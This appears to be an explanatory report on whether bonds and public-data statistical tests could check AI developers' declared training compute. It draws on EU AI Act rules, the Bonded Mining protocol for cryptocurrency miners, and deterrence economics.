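# Forfeitable bonds and public-data tests as a check on declared AI training compute

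## What AI developers declare about training compute, and what a bond would add

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.) The largest models take more than 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York use training compute to decide which developers must do extra safety work, and the EU requires developers to report the figure for any model above 10^25 FLOP.

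AI developers report their own training compute, and regulators have little to check the figure against. One possible remedy combines a deposit with a statistical test. The developer, or a cloud company that rents out the chips, declares how much compute the training used and deposits money as a bond. An outsider then tests the declaration against public evidence, such as satellite pictures of a data center or the published size of a model, and the declarer gets the money back only if the declaration passes. The idea comes from a 2019 protocol for cryptocurrency miners. Nobody appears to have published a full version for AI developers, so any judgment of it has to rely on evidence from neighboring fields.

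### Why regulators count operations

A regulator would rather measure what a model can do, but that is hard to know before the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, lists four advantages of using training compute instead. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts. Third parties such as cloud companies can potentially verify it without seeing trade secrets. And because compute costs money, a compute threshold mainly affects the richest firms.

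Training compute has become a weaker guide to capability, though. Erben and colleagues note that some models now gain part of their capability by reasoning at length when they answer a question, rather than from training, and that some learn from text written by other models. Better algorithms also produce more capability from the same number of operations. Erben and colleagues still consider training compute the best proxy for capability available before a model's release. They recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of capability.

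### Two ways to count

Developers can count from the hardware or from the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both. The hardware count multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the duration of training in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilization, the share of peak speed the run achieves. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, would perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days (5.18 million seconds) at 40 percent utilization.

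The count from the model needs only its size and the amount of data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). The factor of six is there because each token requires about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the network, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so applying the formula to their total parameter count would overstate their compute several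 times over.

The two counts draw on different records, so agreement between them is some evidence of honesty. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 17.3 trillion tokens also takes about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the 60-day run above. Erben and colleagues name this kind of agreement as one way to verify a declaration, but it mainly helps someone who can see the records. An outsider who knows the chips and dates of that run but not its utilization, typically between 30 and 50 percent, can place the total only between 1.6 and 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

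### What the law requires today

The strictest reporting rule is in the EU's AI Act. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, current to July 27, 2026, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider (the company that puts the model on the European market) must then assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. *Article 52* in the same edition requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes this threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. The provider may argue that its model is harmless despite its size. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission may still designate the model as having systemic risk.

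The European Commission asks providers to include in their notification an estimate of training compute, in FLOP to two significant figures, and a description of the method. It expects them to make the estimate before the main training run begins. The first declaration is therefore a forecast, which can be wrong even if the provider is honest, so a bond would have to attach to a later figure. The natural candidate is in the technical documentation, which, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, must cover computational resources and energy consumption and stay up to date throughout the model's life. Providers give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require it to include their compute.

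The guidelines ask for an estimate that is accurate, in the provider's best judgment, to within 30 percent of the reported number. They are not binding, but the European Commission says it will base enforcement on them. A provider that reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, stays within that margin even if the true figure is nearly 1.29 × 10^25. If the provider knew the true figure, it broke the rule, but an outsider cannot tell what it knew. A test should therefore take money from a bond only when the gap exceeds the margin, because penalizing smaller gaps would punish developers for complying with the guidelines.

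Companies can already be fined for breaching these duties. *Article 101* in the European Commission's edition allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches, including incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The 3 percent limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2, 2026. It says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it prefers to start with technical dialogue with companies and use formal powers where dialogue fails. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information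 on August 24.

The American state laws require less. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish safety information, and the largest must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. California's penalties reach $1 million per violation; New York's reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires developers to file their compute figures. Each company determines for itself whether it exceeds the threshold, so a false declaration would mostly consist of saying nothing. A bond would therefore need an explicit statement to cover, such as a promise that none of the company's models exceeds 10^26 operations.

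The temptation to under-declare compute depends on where the threshold is set. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. A company that trains with 10^26 FLOP would have to hide nine-tenths of its compute to stay within the threshold, while one that trains with 1.2 × 10^25 would have to hide only a sixth, which is much harder to detect from outside. Keeping a model in-house may not exempt it, because the European Commission treats a model as being on the market if the provider uses it internally for processes essential to a service it sells. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, makes this point to companies that assume otherwise.

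### How a figure can move without a lie

Both sides have to agree on what a declaration should include before anyone can call it false. The European Commission's general rule is that providers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute for fine-tuning, the later and smaller rounds of training, and for generating synthetic training data that the developer keeps private, including any data it discards. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute used to generate all 100.

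The exceptions are wide. Providers may leave out compute for:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and safety testing
- exploratory research and failed experiments that taught only the staff something
- the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new model learns, a technique known as distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training
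- repeating calculations in order to save memory

Suppose a developer spends 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP on the main run, 1.5 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data and 1.0 × 10^24 on fine-tuning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, and the developer must notify. If it puts the synthetic data online, the compute used to generate that data no longer counts, and the total falls to 9.0 × 10^24 even though the developer used the same amount of compute. Distillation can change the figure much more, since much of a small model's ability may come from a parent model that took ten times as much compute to train, none of which is included in the small model's total.

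The last exception matters for outside tests. A developer short of memory can discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. Done throughout, this adds about one more forward pass, so the chips perform roughly eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. An estimate based on chips or electricity will then be a third higher than what an honest developer has to declare, which alone exceeds the 30 percent margin. Failed experiments and safety tests, which may run on the same machines, widen the gap. A test based on physical evidence would therefore tend to make honest developers appear to under-declare, unless the tester corrects for the exclusions or the bond covers a simpler quantity, such as everything the site computed in a given period.

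### Two directions of misreporting

Under-declaration means reporting less compute than one used, and its obvious motive is to stay below a threshold. Over-declaration means reporting more, which a startup might do to convince investors that it trains on the scale of the leading laboratories, or a cloud company might do to sell capacity it does not have. The European rules are designed mainly to address under-declaration, but over-declaration is the greater risk for investors and customers.

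Evidence that exposes over-declaration can be useless against under-declaration. The site with 10,000 chips could perform at most 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP if it ran at full capacity for 60 days. If its owner claims to have trained a model there in that time with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, public evidence of the number of chips is enough to refute the claim. If the owner declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the same evidence can't show whether the figure is too low, because the chips may have been idle or used mostly to serve customers. To catch under-declaration, an outsider needs a lower limit on the compute that went into this particular model, and capacity gives only an upper limit. The second formula gives a lower limit where a developer has published both the parameter count and the number of training tokens, but many developers publish neither.

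### Declare, deposit, test, return or forfeit

With those distinctions in place the scheme has four steps.

1. The developer or cloud provider declares a figure, under a written rule on what counts and for a stated model or period.
2. It deposits a bond with a regulator or another neutral holder.
3. After a set time a tester compares the declaration with an estimate from public data. The rule for failing is fixed beforehand, for example an estimate more than twice the declared figure.
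4. If the declaration passes, the holder returns the money. If it fails, and the developer cannot explain the gap on appeal, the holder keeps part or all of it, which people who run such schemes call slashing.

A bond may well be a smaller threat than a fine of 3 percent of turnover, but it has practical advantages. The money is already in hand, which matters when the developer is abroad, close to bankruptcy or ready to litigate for years. Forfeiture is triggered by a published rule. For a fine, the Commission must establish intent or negligence, hear the company, and then defend the amount before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel it. A bond could also cover claims that no statute covers, including those a cloud company makes to its customers. But a bond does not improve the evidence. Forfeiture still depends on the test in the third step, and because the rule disregards intent,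 people who told the truth will sometimes lose money.

Statisticians describe such a test by two numbers. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest party. The detection rate is the probability that it flags one that did misreport. For a given quality of evidence, one can lower the first only by lowering the second as well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that outside estimates scatter around the truth in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that about two-thirds of them land within a factor of 1.5 of it. A tester who accepts a 5 percent false-alarm rate should flag any declaration that the estimate exceeds by a factor of 1.95. A tester who accepts only 1 percent has to wait for a factor of 2.57. The chances of a flag are then:

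| True compute ÷ declared compute | Flagged under the 5% rule | Flagged under the 1% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact declaration) | 5% | 1% |
| 1.3 (edge of the EU margin) | 16% | 5% |
| 2 | 53% | 27% |
| 4 | 96% | 86% |

The second row shows a problem with the scheme. A developer whose true compute is 1.3 times its careful estimate has followed the European guidelines, but under the looser rule it would still have about a one in six chance of losing its deposit.

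Who forfeits deposits also depends heavily on how common lying is. Suppose 100 developers post bonds, of whom 90 declare their compute exactly and 10 declare half of what they used. The 5 percent rule flags on average 4.5 of the honest developers and 5.3 of the others, so nearly half of the forfeited deposits belong to developers who told the truth. The 1 percent rule lowers that share to a quarter but lets more than seven of the ten false declarations pass.

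## A simulated design: bonded cryptocurrency miners tested on public data

These error rates depend on how precise the public evidence is, and cryptocurrency mining produces very precise evidence. *Bonded Mining* (Bissias, Thibodeau and Levine, 2019) describes a scheme in which miners declare their computing speed, deposit coins, and lose them if a statistical test contradicts the declaration. In simulations, the test penalized no honest miner in 1,000 years of mining. It always caught a miner with half the network's computing power that ran at a fifth of its declared speed, but it usually missed small miners who did the same.

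### Hash rate and block times

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin records its transactions in a public list, the blockchain, which grows one block at a time. Miners are people and companies who compete to add the next block, and the winner receives new coins. To win, a miner has to find a block whose hash falls below a target. A hash is a number that a fixed formula computes from the block's contents. It is easy to calculate but impossible to predict, so a miner can only change a small part of the block and try again. *Estimation of Miner Hash Rates and Consensus on Blockchains* (Ozisik, Bissias and Levine, 2017) compares each attempt to drawing a random number between 0 and 2^256.

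A miner's hash rate is the number of attempts it makes per second. The difficulty is the average number of attempts that a block takes, so:

expected time per block = difficulty ÷ hash rate

Suppose the difficulty is 6,000 and all miners together make 10 attempts per second. They find a block every 600 seconds on average, which is Bitcoin's ten-minute target. A miner with 1 percent of the network makes one attempt every ten seconds and finds a block every 60,000 seconds, or 16.7 hours, on average. The real numbers are far larger. *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain* (Bowden, Keeler and colleagues, 2018) gives about 6.2 × 10^21 attempts per block and 10^19 attempts per second.

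Block times stay steady only if the difficulty follows the hash rate. Bitcoin recalculates the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, about every two weeks, from the time the previous 2,016 took. This method reacts only after the hash rate has changed, and miners can move their machines to another currency within minutes. Bissias, Thibodeau and Levine simulated two weeks of large swings in hash rate under the rules of Bitcoin Cash, a smaller relative of Bitcoin. The expected block time varied from 250 seconds to nearly 1,500. They proposed asking miners in advance how fast they would work and setting the difficulty from the sum of their answers. A false answer would then disrupt block times for the whole currency, so they attached a bond to each answer.

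### One penalty for changing plans, another for lying

Each miner commits to a hash rate before starting each block and reports the average rate it actually used after finding it. It also deposits b coins with each block, and they stay locked until it has found another n blocks, so an established miner always has n deposits at stake. The number n depends on the miner's size, so that deposits stay locked for about 70 days. For a miner with 1 percent of the network, n is 100, and for a miner with half, it is 5,000.

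A miner who admits that it departed from its commitment pays in proportion. If c is the committed rate and r the reported one, then:

refund = b × (1 − |r − c| ÷ c), but never less than zero

A miner who committed to 100 units and reports either 80 or 120 loses a fifth of one deposit. A miner whose report fails the statistical test loses far more. In their analysis of attacks, Bissias and colleagues assume that such a miner forfeits all n deposits and has to start again as a newcomer. The other miners enforce these penalties without a regulator by running the same calculation and ignoring any block in which a miner pays itself too large a refund.

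Because the penalty for lying is much larger than the penalty for admitting a shortfall, honesty can cost less even when the test rarely catches a lie. Suppose a miner with 1 percent of the network works at a fifth of its committed rate for two blocks. Admitting the shortfall costs 80 percent of two deposits, or 1.6b. Lying puts 100b at risk, and the simulations gave a 3.3 percent detection rate for such a miner, so the expected loss is 3.3b.

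Such a division would also suit AI developers. A bond could charge little or nothing for correcting the forecast European providers make before training, and reserve the full penalty for a false final figure.

A miner who stops working produces no blocks to test, so the protocol needs a separate rule for this case. Bissias and colleagues give the example of a miner with 10 percent of the network, who should find a block every 100 minutes. If 20 hours pass without one, the miner loses its whole bond. The protocol also limits how much miners may commit, since an exaggerated commitment would raise the difficulty for everyone. In the suggested settings, established miners may commit to at most twice their recent average, and newcomers together may supply no more than 5 percent of all commitments.

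### Testing a report against block times

The test uses the time between one miner's blocks. Every attempt has the same tiny chance of success, regardless of past failures. Waiting times therefore follow an exponential distribution, in which the probability of waiting more than x times the average is e^(−x). About 37 percent of waits are longer than the average, and 5 percent are longer than three times the average.

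For each block the tester calculates:

X = T × r ÷ D

Here T is the time since the miner's previous block, r is the hash rate it reported for that time, and D is the average difficulty. If the report is true, the expected wait is D ÷ r, so X is the actual wait divided by the expected wait. In the example above, a miner who reports 0.1 attempts per second and takes 90,000 seconds to find a block has X = 90,000 × 0.1 ÷ 6,000 = 1.5. If the reports are true, the values of X follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, regardless of the miner's size or changes in difficulty. If the miner worked at a fifth of the reported rate, the mean of X is 5.

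A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then checks whether a series of X values fits the expected exponential distribution. The tester finds the largest gap, across all possible values, between the share of observations below a value and the share the distribution predicts. The p-value is the probability that an honest miner would show a gap at least that large. The miner fails if the p-value is below a threshold fixed in advance, so the threshold is also the false-alarm rate of a single test.

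Bissias and colleagues apply the test to two windows, one covering about a day and a half of expected mining and the other about 70 days, and a miner has to pass both. They test the whole distribution because a miner could cheat a test of the average by doing all its work early in the window and then leaving.

For example, the miner with 1 percent of the network might drop to a fifth of its declared rate and continue to report the full rate. The short window contains only two of its blocks, and the threshold is 10^(−7). If both waits are long and the shorter one is x times the length expected at the declared rate, the p-value is 2 × e^(−2x). This falls below 10^(−7) only when x exceeds 8.4, so both waits have to be longer than 140 hours, or nearly six days. The dishonest miner's waits average 83 hours. Each exceeds 140 hours with probability e^(−8.4 ÷ 5), about 19 percent, and both do so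 with probability 3.5 percent, close to the 3.3 percent in the simulation.

Two blocks provide very little evidence, though the choice of test also matters. Adding the two waits together and testing the total at the same threshold would catch this miner about 10 percent of the time. Loosening the threshold to 1 percent would help more, because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would then catch it about 35 percent of the time. But the protocol repeats the test at every block, about 526 times a year for a miner of this size, so an honest miner would fail about five times a year. AI developers would make far fewer declarations, so a regulator could accept a higher false-alarm rate for each test.

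A miner with half the network is much easier to catch. It should find 100 blocks in the same day and a half. If it drops to a fifth of that rate, the largest gap between the observed and expected distributions is about 0.53. With 100 blocks, a gap of 0.38 is enough to fail the test even at a threshold of 10^(−12).

### What the simulations found

Bissias and colleagues simulated two kinds of attack. In the short attack, the miner works at a fifth of its declared rate for the last blocks of the window, which takes about a week. In the long attack, the miner's rate wanders in random steps of about 1 percent per block while its reports stay the same. The table gives detection rates at the end of a miner's first full window, from 1,000 trials for each miner size.

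| Miner's share of the network | Blocks in short and long windows | Threshold | Short attack detected | Long attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 and 100 | 10^(−7) | 3.3% | 27.1% |
| 10% | 20 and 1,000 | 10^(−10) | 10.8% | 65.3% |
| 25% | 50 and 2,500 | 10^(−12) | 83.7% | 66.0% |
| 50% | 100 and 5,000 | 10^(−12) | 100% | 54.6% |

The probability of detection rises if the attack continues, because every new block brings another test. About 30 days after the first window, it had reached about 50 percent even for the smallest miners.

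The 27.1 percent figure for long attacks by the smallest miners looks too high for the attack as described. After 100 random steps of 1 percent, a miner's rate will typically have moved by about 10 percent. But with 100 blocks and a threshold of 10^(−7), the test has a reasonable chance of failing a miner only if its average rate is wrong by a factor of about two. The simulated miners' rates may have drifted further than the description implies. The calculation above does reproduce the short-attack figure.

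No honest miner of any size failed in 1,000 simulated years, so the false-alarm rate is at most 0.3 percent per year, with 95 percent confidence. The thresholds imply an even lower rate of at most about 0.01 percent per year, because each of the year's 526 tests has a false-alarm rate of at most 2 × 10^(−7).

The rule against silence is less safe for honest miners, and these simulations did not cover it. An honest miner with 10 percent of the network finds about 5,256 blocks a year, and each wait between blocks has a 6 × 10^(−6) probability of lasting more than 20 hours. It would lose its bond by chance in about 3 percent of years, ten times the upper limit for the statistical test. Allowing 30 hours instead of 20 would reduce this to below 0.01 percent.

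The simulations provide little evidence about whether bonds deter anyone. Bissias and colleagues simulated how miners respond to the cost of breaking a commitment, but they assumed that all miners report honestly and chose in advance how much each would pay to change its rate. When miners were willing to forfeit up to a quarter of each deposit, block times stayed closer to the target than under the Bitcoin Cash rules. When they were willing to forfeit all of it, deviations lasted longer than under those rules, though the largest was smaller. Bissias and colleagues leave the size of the deposit open but suggest a tenth of the block reward as one option, which would lock up about 10 percent of a miner's rewards for 70 days and could hurt miners with thin profit margins.

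### Why splitting into small identities pays

A large miner can pose as many small ones, each with its own account. Bissias and colleagues tried to give honest miners no reason to do this. The total deposit is proportional to hash rate, and the lock-up time and the risk of losing the deposit by mistake are meant to be the same for all miners. They did not do the same for dishonest miners, and they acknowledge that an attacker may reduce its penalty by splitting.

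A miner with half the network that carries out the short attack under its own name is almost certain to fail the test and lose 5,000b. If it appears as 50 miners with 1 percent each, it deposits the same total, but each identity has only a 3.3 percent chance of failing and losing its 100b. The expected loss falls from 5,000b to 165b. At least one of the 50 will still fail with a probability of 81 percent, but the others keep their deposits because nobody can show that they belong to the same miner. The limit on newcomers slows the build-up of so many identities but doesn't prevent it.

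Everyone would still notice the attack, because the network would lose 40 percent of its hash rate and the average time between blocks would rise from 10 minutes to almost 17. Public data would show that somebody was lying but not who, and forfeiting a bond can only punish a known depositor.

The smallest miners matter most to the design because a larger miner can split into several small ones to get the low detection rate found at 1 percent of the network. The protocol cannot handle miners with less than 0.5 percent, whose short window would contain less than one block, and Bissias and colleagues tested none below 1 percent. This excludes few people directly, since miners with at least 1 percent supplied 99.4 percent of Bitcoin's hash rate in the spring of 2019, and smaller ones can join a pool. Bissias and colleagues suggest that miners could publish additional evidence of partial work,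 which would allow the test to cover much smaller miners.

*Bonded Mining* describes its work as preliminary and recommends that others investigate the protocol's limitations before anyone deploys it. That investigation doesn't seem to have happened. The lead author's next design for adjusting difficulty, *Radium* (Bissias, 2020), goes back to estimating the hash rate from past block times and does not cite *Bonded Mining*. No later extension or working version appears to exist, so the evidence for the protocol consists of its authors' simulations.

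### What a public-data test needs

The test depends on four conditions:

- The work itself produces public evidence that nobody can forge.
- Evidence from honest participants follows a known distribution.
- There are many independent observations of each participant.
- Each participant has only one identity.

Mining meets the condition on evidence almost completely. Anyone can check a block's hash in an instant, and producing a valid block takes, on average, the full number of attempts. Miners also want to publish their blocks because they get paid for them. The timestamps are the weak point, because each miner writes the time into its own block. Bowden and colleagues found that 13,618 of Bitcoin's first 500,000 blocks carried an earlier time than the block before them. *Timestamp Manipulation* (2025) describes attacks on other currencies that exploit the same freedom to set the time. Bitcoin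 rejects times more than two hours in the future, so false timestamps can distort the measured wait for a single block but can't hide that 100 blocks took a week. Bissias and colleagues assumed accurate clocks and left the problem for later study.

AI training produces no comparable evidence. A training run uses electricity and occupies chips, but neither shows which model the chips were working on, and a published parameter count is only another statement by the developer. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) describes a design that could in principle change this. It produces mining-style certificates from matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computation in AI training. The chip adds unpredictable noise to the two matrices, multiplies them block by block, and hashes the intermediate results. Occasionally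 a hash falls below a target and becomes a certificate. The noise has a simple structure, so removing it afterwards takes little computation, and the extra work is small for large matrices. The certificates arrive at random in the same way as Bitcoin's blocks, so a test like that of Bonded Mining could use them. The design's security depends on an unproven conjecture that no shortcut exists.

Pearl, a cryptocurrency that launched in late April 2026 according to Tom's Hardware's *New AI compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush*, has put this design into practice. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, found that Pearl's certificates prove that a miner did the multiplication correctly but not where the matrices came from. Basu wrote a program that multiplied random numbers, and a mining pool accepted 44 of its results. The most common mining software also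 contained no sign of AI code. Basu concludes that the whole network, equivalent to about 320,000 graphics chips, does no useful AI work. The evidence for this conclusion is less direct than the evidence about the certificates, because it comes mainly from one program and one pool with about a fifth of the network.

A statistical test of the matrices would not solve this problem. Basu found that uniformly random matrices are easy to tell from the numbers inside a real AI model, which cluster around zero. But a miner can pass a simple check with almost no extra effort by drawing random numbers from a bell curve instead. A Bitcoin miner can't shape its results this way because it has no control over which attempts succeed.

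The condition of a known distribution also holds well for mining. *Entropy-Based Evidence for Bitcoin's Discrete Time Mechanism* (2026) finds that Bitcoin's block times from 2016 to 2024 closely fit an exponential distribution, with an average of 585 seconds. Bowden and colleagues found departures from this distribution over longer periods, mainly because the hash rate changes while the difficulty stays fixed. Bonded Mining corrects for these changes by scaling each wait by the reported rate and the difficulty. No similar law describes the errors in outside estimates of training compute. A tester would have to learn their distribution from past cases in which the true figure later became known, and a few dozen cases could not justify a false-alarm rate of one in ten million.

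Independent observations are even scarcer. Even a miner with 1 percent of the network produces more than 500 blocks a year, each with its own random wait, while a training run has a single total. Repeated estimates of that total help less than independent ones would, because they can share the same error. For example, an analyst who mistakes the type of chip in a data center will repeat the mistake with each of twelve monthly satellite pictures.

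Ozisik and colleagues show how miners could provide more evidence of their hash rate from the same work. Each miner would regularly publish the lowest hash it had found so far, even if it was not low enough for a block. If the miner cooperates, an observer can use these reports to estimate its hash rate much more accurately than from blocks alone. AI developers could also make a test stronger by publishing more measurements, but these would need protection against forgery.

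Identity is the condition that AI developers meet better than miners do. A company that sells AI models in Europe has a legal name and an address, although it could divide its training among subsidiaries or rented machines. A blockchain may identify miners only by account number. *Twisted by the Pools* (2022) describes methods for grouping accounts that probably belong to the same miner. These methods link many blocks to known mining pools but leave others unidentified.

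A dispute in 2025 shows how hard it can be to check even a very public claim. The blockchain project Qubic announced that it had taken over 51 percent of the mining of Monero, a currency designed to hide who receives payments. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, or 23.4 percent. Qubic's share approached or briefly passed half in some hours but never reached 51 percent over a full day or week. Lee and Kim needed data that volunteers had collected from Qubic's network, and keys that Qubic disclosed after each week. When the volunteers began to reconstruct its blocks, Qubic encrypted its messages and held back part of the data, so outsiders could see progressively less. An AI developer that knows which public evidence a tester relies on could restrict that evidence in the same way.

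### At least, but not at most

A valid block proves that someone did a certain amount of work, on average, to find it, but not that the miner did no other work elsewhere. Bonded Mining can detect a miner that reports too low a rate only if the miner publishes all its blocks under the same name, because the blocks then arrive too quickly for the reported rate. A miner that reports only half its machines and runs the rest under another name, or on another currency, passes the test.

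This limit matters more for AI than for mining. Miners attacking the difficulty usually have reason to overstate their speed, and a shortage of blocks will expose them. A developer who wants to stay below a legal threshold has reason to understate its compute. If training produced certificates like Pearl's, the developer could switch them off for part of the run, since no block reward would depend on them. The certificates could refute an overstated figure, but they could not show that a low figure was complete.

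To show that a developer used at most a given amount of compute, rather than at least that amount, a verifier has to account for everything the chips could have done. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a developer who wants to prove that it trained no model above a threshold would have to verify every workload in its data centers, show that none belonged to such a training run, and show that together they used the full capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting and estimated in June 2025 that it could be feasible within a year. It also estimated that proof-of-work-style checks for many common uses of AI chips were two to six years away.

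The sums may not balance even for an honest operator, since developers need not declare calculations they repeat to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which these repeated calculations raise the true total to 1.5 times the declared one. A dishonest operator could exploit differences between machines. In an example from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), one server can do either 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B in a given time, while another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 operations of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, which seems to use both fully. It then secretly swaps the tasks, finishes them in half the time, and can use the other half for hidden work. Compute accounting also covers only the machines the verifier knows about, so finding undeclared data centers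 remains a separate task.

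## Theory: how large a bond must be to deter a false declaration

A bond deters lying if a developer loses more, on average, than it gains from a false declaration. The required size of the bond depends mainly on how well the test separates liars from honest developers. If a lie is worth $500 million and the test catches half of all liars, a bond of about $1 billion is enough. If the test catches one liar in twenty, the bond has to be $12.5 billion, and keeping that much money on deposit costs an honest developer about $1 billion a year.

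### The basic condition

Let G be the developer's gain from a false declaration, B the bond, p the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. Suppose that a flagged developer loses the whole bond, and that developers care only about their average result. A liar then expects G − p × B, and an honest developer expects −a × B. Lying does not pay if:

(p − a) × B > G

An honest developer can still lose the bond to a false alarm. Declaring truthfully lowers the probability of losing it from p, the detection rate, to a, the false-alarm rate. The difference p − a is the detection gap, and the bond must exceed G, the gain from a false declaration, divided by that gap. If the test flagged honest developers as often as liars, no bond would be large enough.

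Honest developers lose a × B on average through false alarms, and they give up the return the bonded money would have earned elsewhere. Liars give up the same return, so losing it affects whether developers agree to post a bond but not whether they declare truthfully.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer would gain $500 million from a false declaration, the false-alarm rate is 1 percent and the capital cost is 8 percent a year. With a detection rate of 50 percent, the bond has to be $500 million ÷ (0.50 − 0.01), or about $1.02 billion. An honest developer then loses $10 million on average to false alarms and pays $82 million a year in capital cost. With a detection rate of 5 percent, the bond has to be $500 million ÷ (0.05 − 0.01), or $12.5 billion. The honest developer then loses $125 million on average to false alarms and pays $1 billion a year in capital cost, which is twice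 the gain from a false declaration.

The detection rate depends on the size of the lie. The table applies the condition to the error rates from the earlier illustration.

| True compute ÷ declared compute | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Bond needed | Average loss to false alarms | Capital cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 86% | $0.59 billion | $6 million | $47 million |
| 4 | 5% | 96% | $0.55 billion | $27 million | $44 million |
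| 2 | 1% | 27% | $1.92 billion | $19 million | $154 million |
| 2 | 5% | 53% | $1.04 billion | $52 million | $83 million |
| 1.3 | 1% | 5% | $12.5 billion | $125 million | $1 billion |
| 1.3 | 5% | 16% | $4.5 billion | $227 million | $364 million |

Lowering a test's false-alarm rate can cost honest developers more than it saves them. To deter a developer from declaring only half its compute, a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate needs nearly twice the bond that a test with a 5 percent rate needs. The lower rate saves an honest developer $33 million in false alarms, but the larger bond adds $71 million a year in capital cost.

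The bond must also be large enough to deter the most tempting lie. A company that hides just enough compute to stay below a legal threshold escapes the same duties as one that hides far more. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) defines the deterrence ratio as the largest ratio of gain to detection gap across all the ways a participant could cheat. For compute declarations, the smallest lie that keeps a company below the threshold will usually have the largest ratio. If the bond's terms allow the 30 percent margin in the European guidelines, the bond cannot be forfeited for the lies in the last two rows.

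A large bond gives honest developers a reason to declare more compute than they used, because doing so protects their deposits from false alarms. With a $12.5 billion bond and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a developer that adds 30 percent to its true figure cuts its average loss to false alarms from $125 million to about $18 million. Qazi assumes no such behavior in his model, but notes that heavy penalties can make costly over-compliance attractive. A regulator would then receive inflated figures from the most careful companies, unless the test also flagged over-declaration.

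### Larger penalties instead of better tests

Economists have long asked whether a regulator can make up for weak detection with a heavier penalty. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit a crime when its expected benefit exceeds that of their other options. For someone who cares only about the average result, a 1 percent chance of a $100 million fine deters as much as a 10 percent chance of a $10 million fine. Detection requires spending on police and courts, while a fine only transfers money, so the cheapest way to deter such offenders is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines.

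Becker also gives a reason to doubt this policy. He cites two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the probability of conviction usually had a stronger effect than the size of the punishment. He interprets this as a sign that offenders like risk. These offenders may be a poor guide to the boards of AI companies, but deterring a board that likes risk would take a larger bond than the formula gives.

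Bonds weaken the case for rare, heavy penalties even if developers are neutral toward risk. A fine costs an honest company nothing until somebody accuses it, while a bond costs every depositor money from the first day. Halving the detection gap doubles the required bond and its capital cost. In the example above, raising the detection rate from 5 to 50 percent saves each honest developer more than $900 million a year in capital cost, so developers themselves might pay for better measurements.

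### What a deposit adds to a fine

A fine deters only as far as the offender can pay it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who may cause an accident and owe $100,000. That person will treat the debt as if it were $30,000. In Shavell's model, when people are liable for every accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care to prevent accidents, and the others take more care the more they own. A startup with $200 million that faces a $1 billion fine is in a similar position, as is a subsidiary that rents its chips and owns little.

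A deposit solves this problem up to the amount B, because the developer must raise the money before it trains. Shavell (2005) examines related rules that require people to hold a minimum of assets or insurance before they engage in a risky activity. However, honest startups may be unable to raise the deposit. A $1 billion bond would be a modest burden for the largest technology companies but would exclude many of their smaller rivals.

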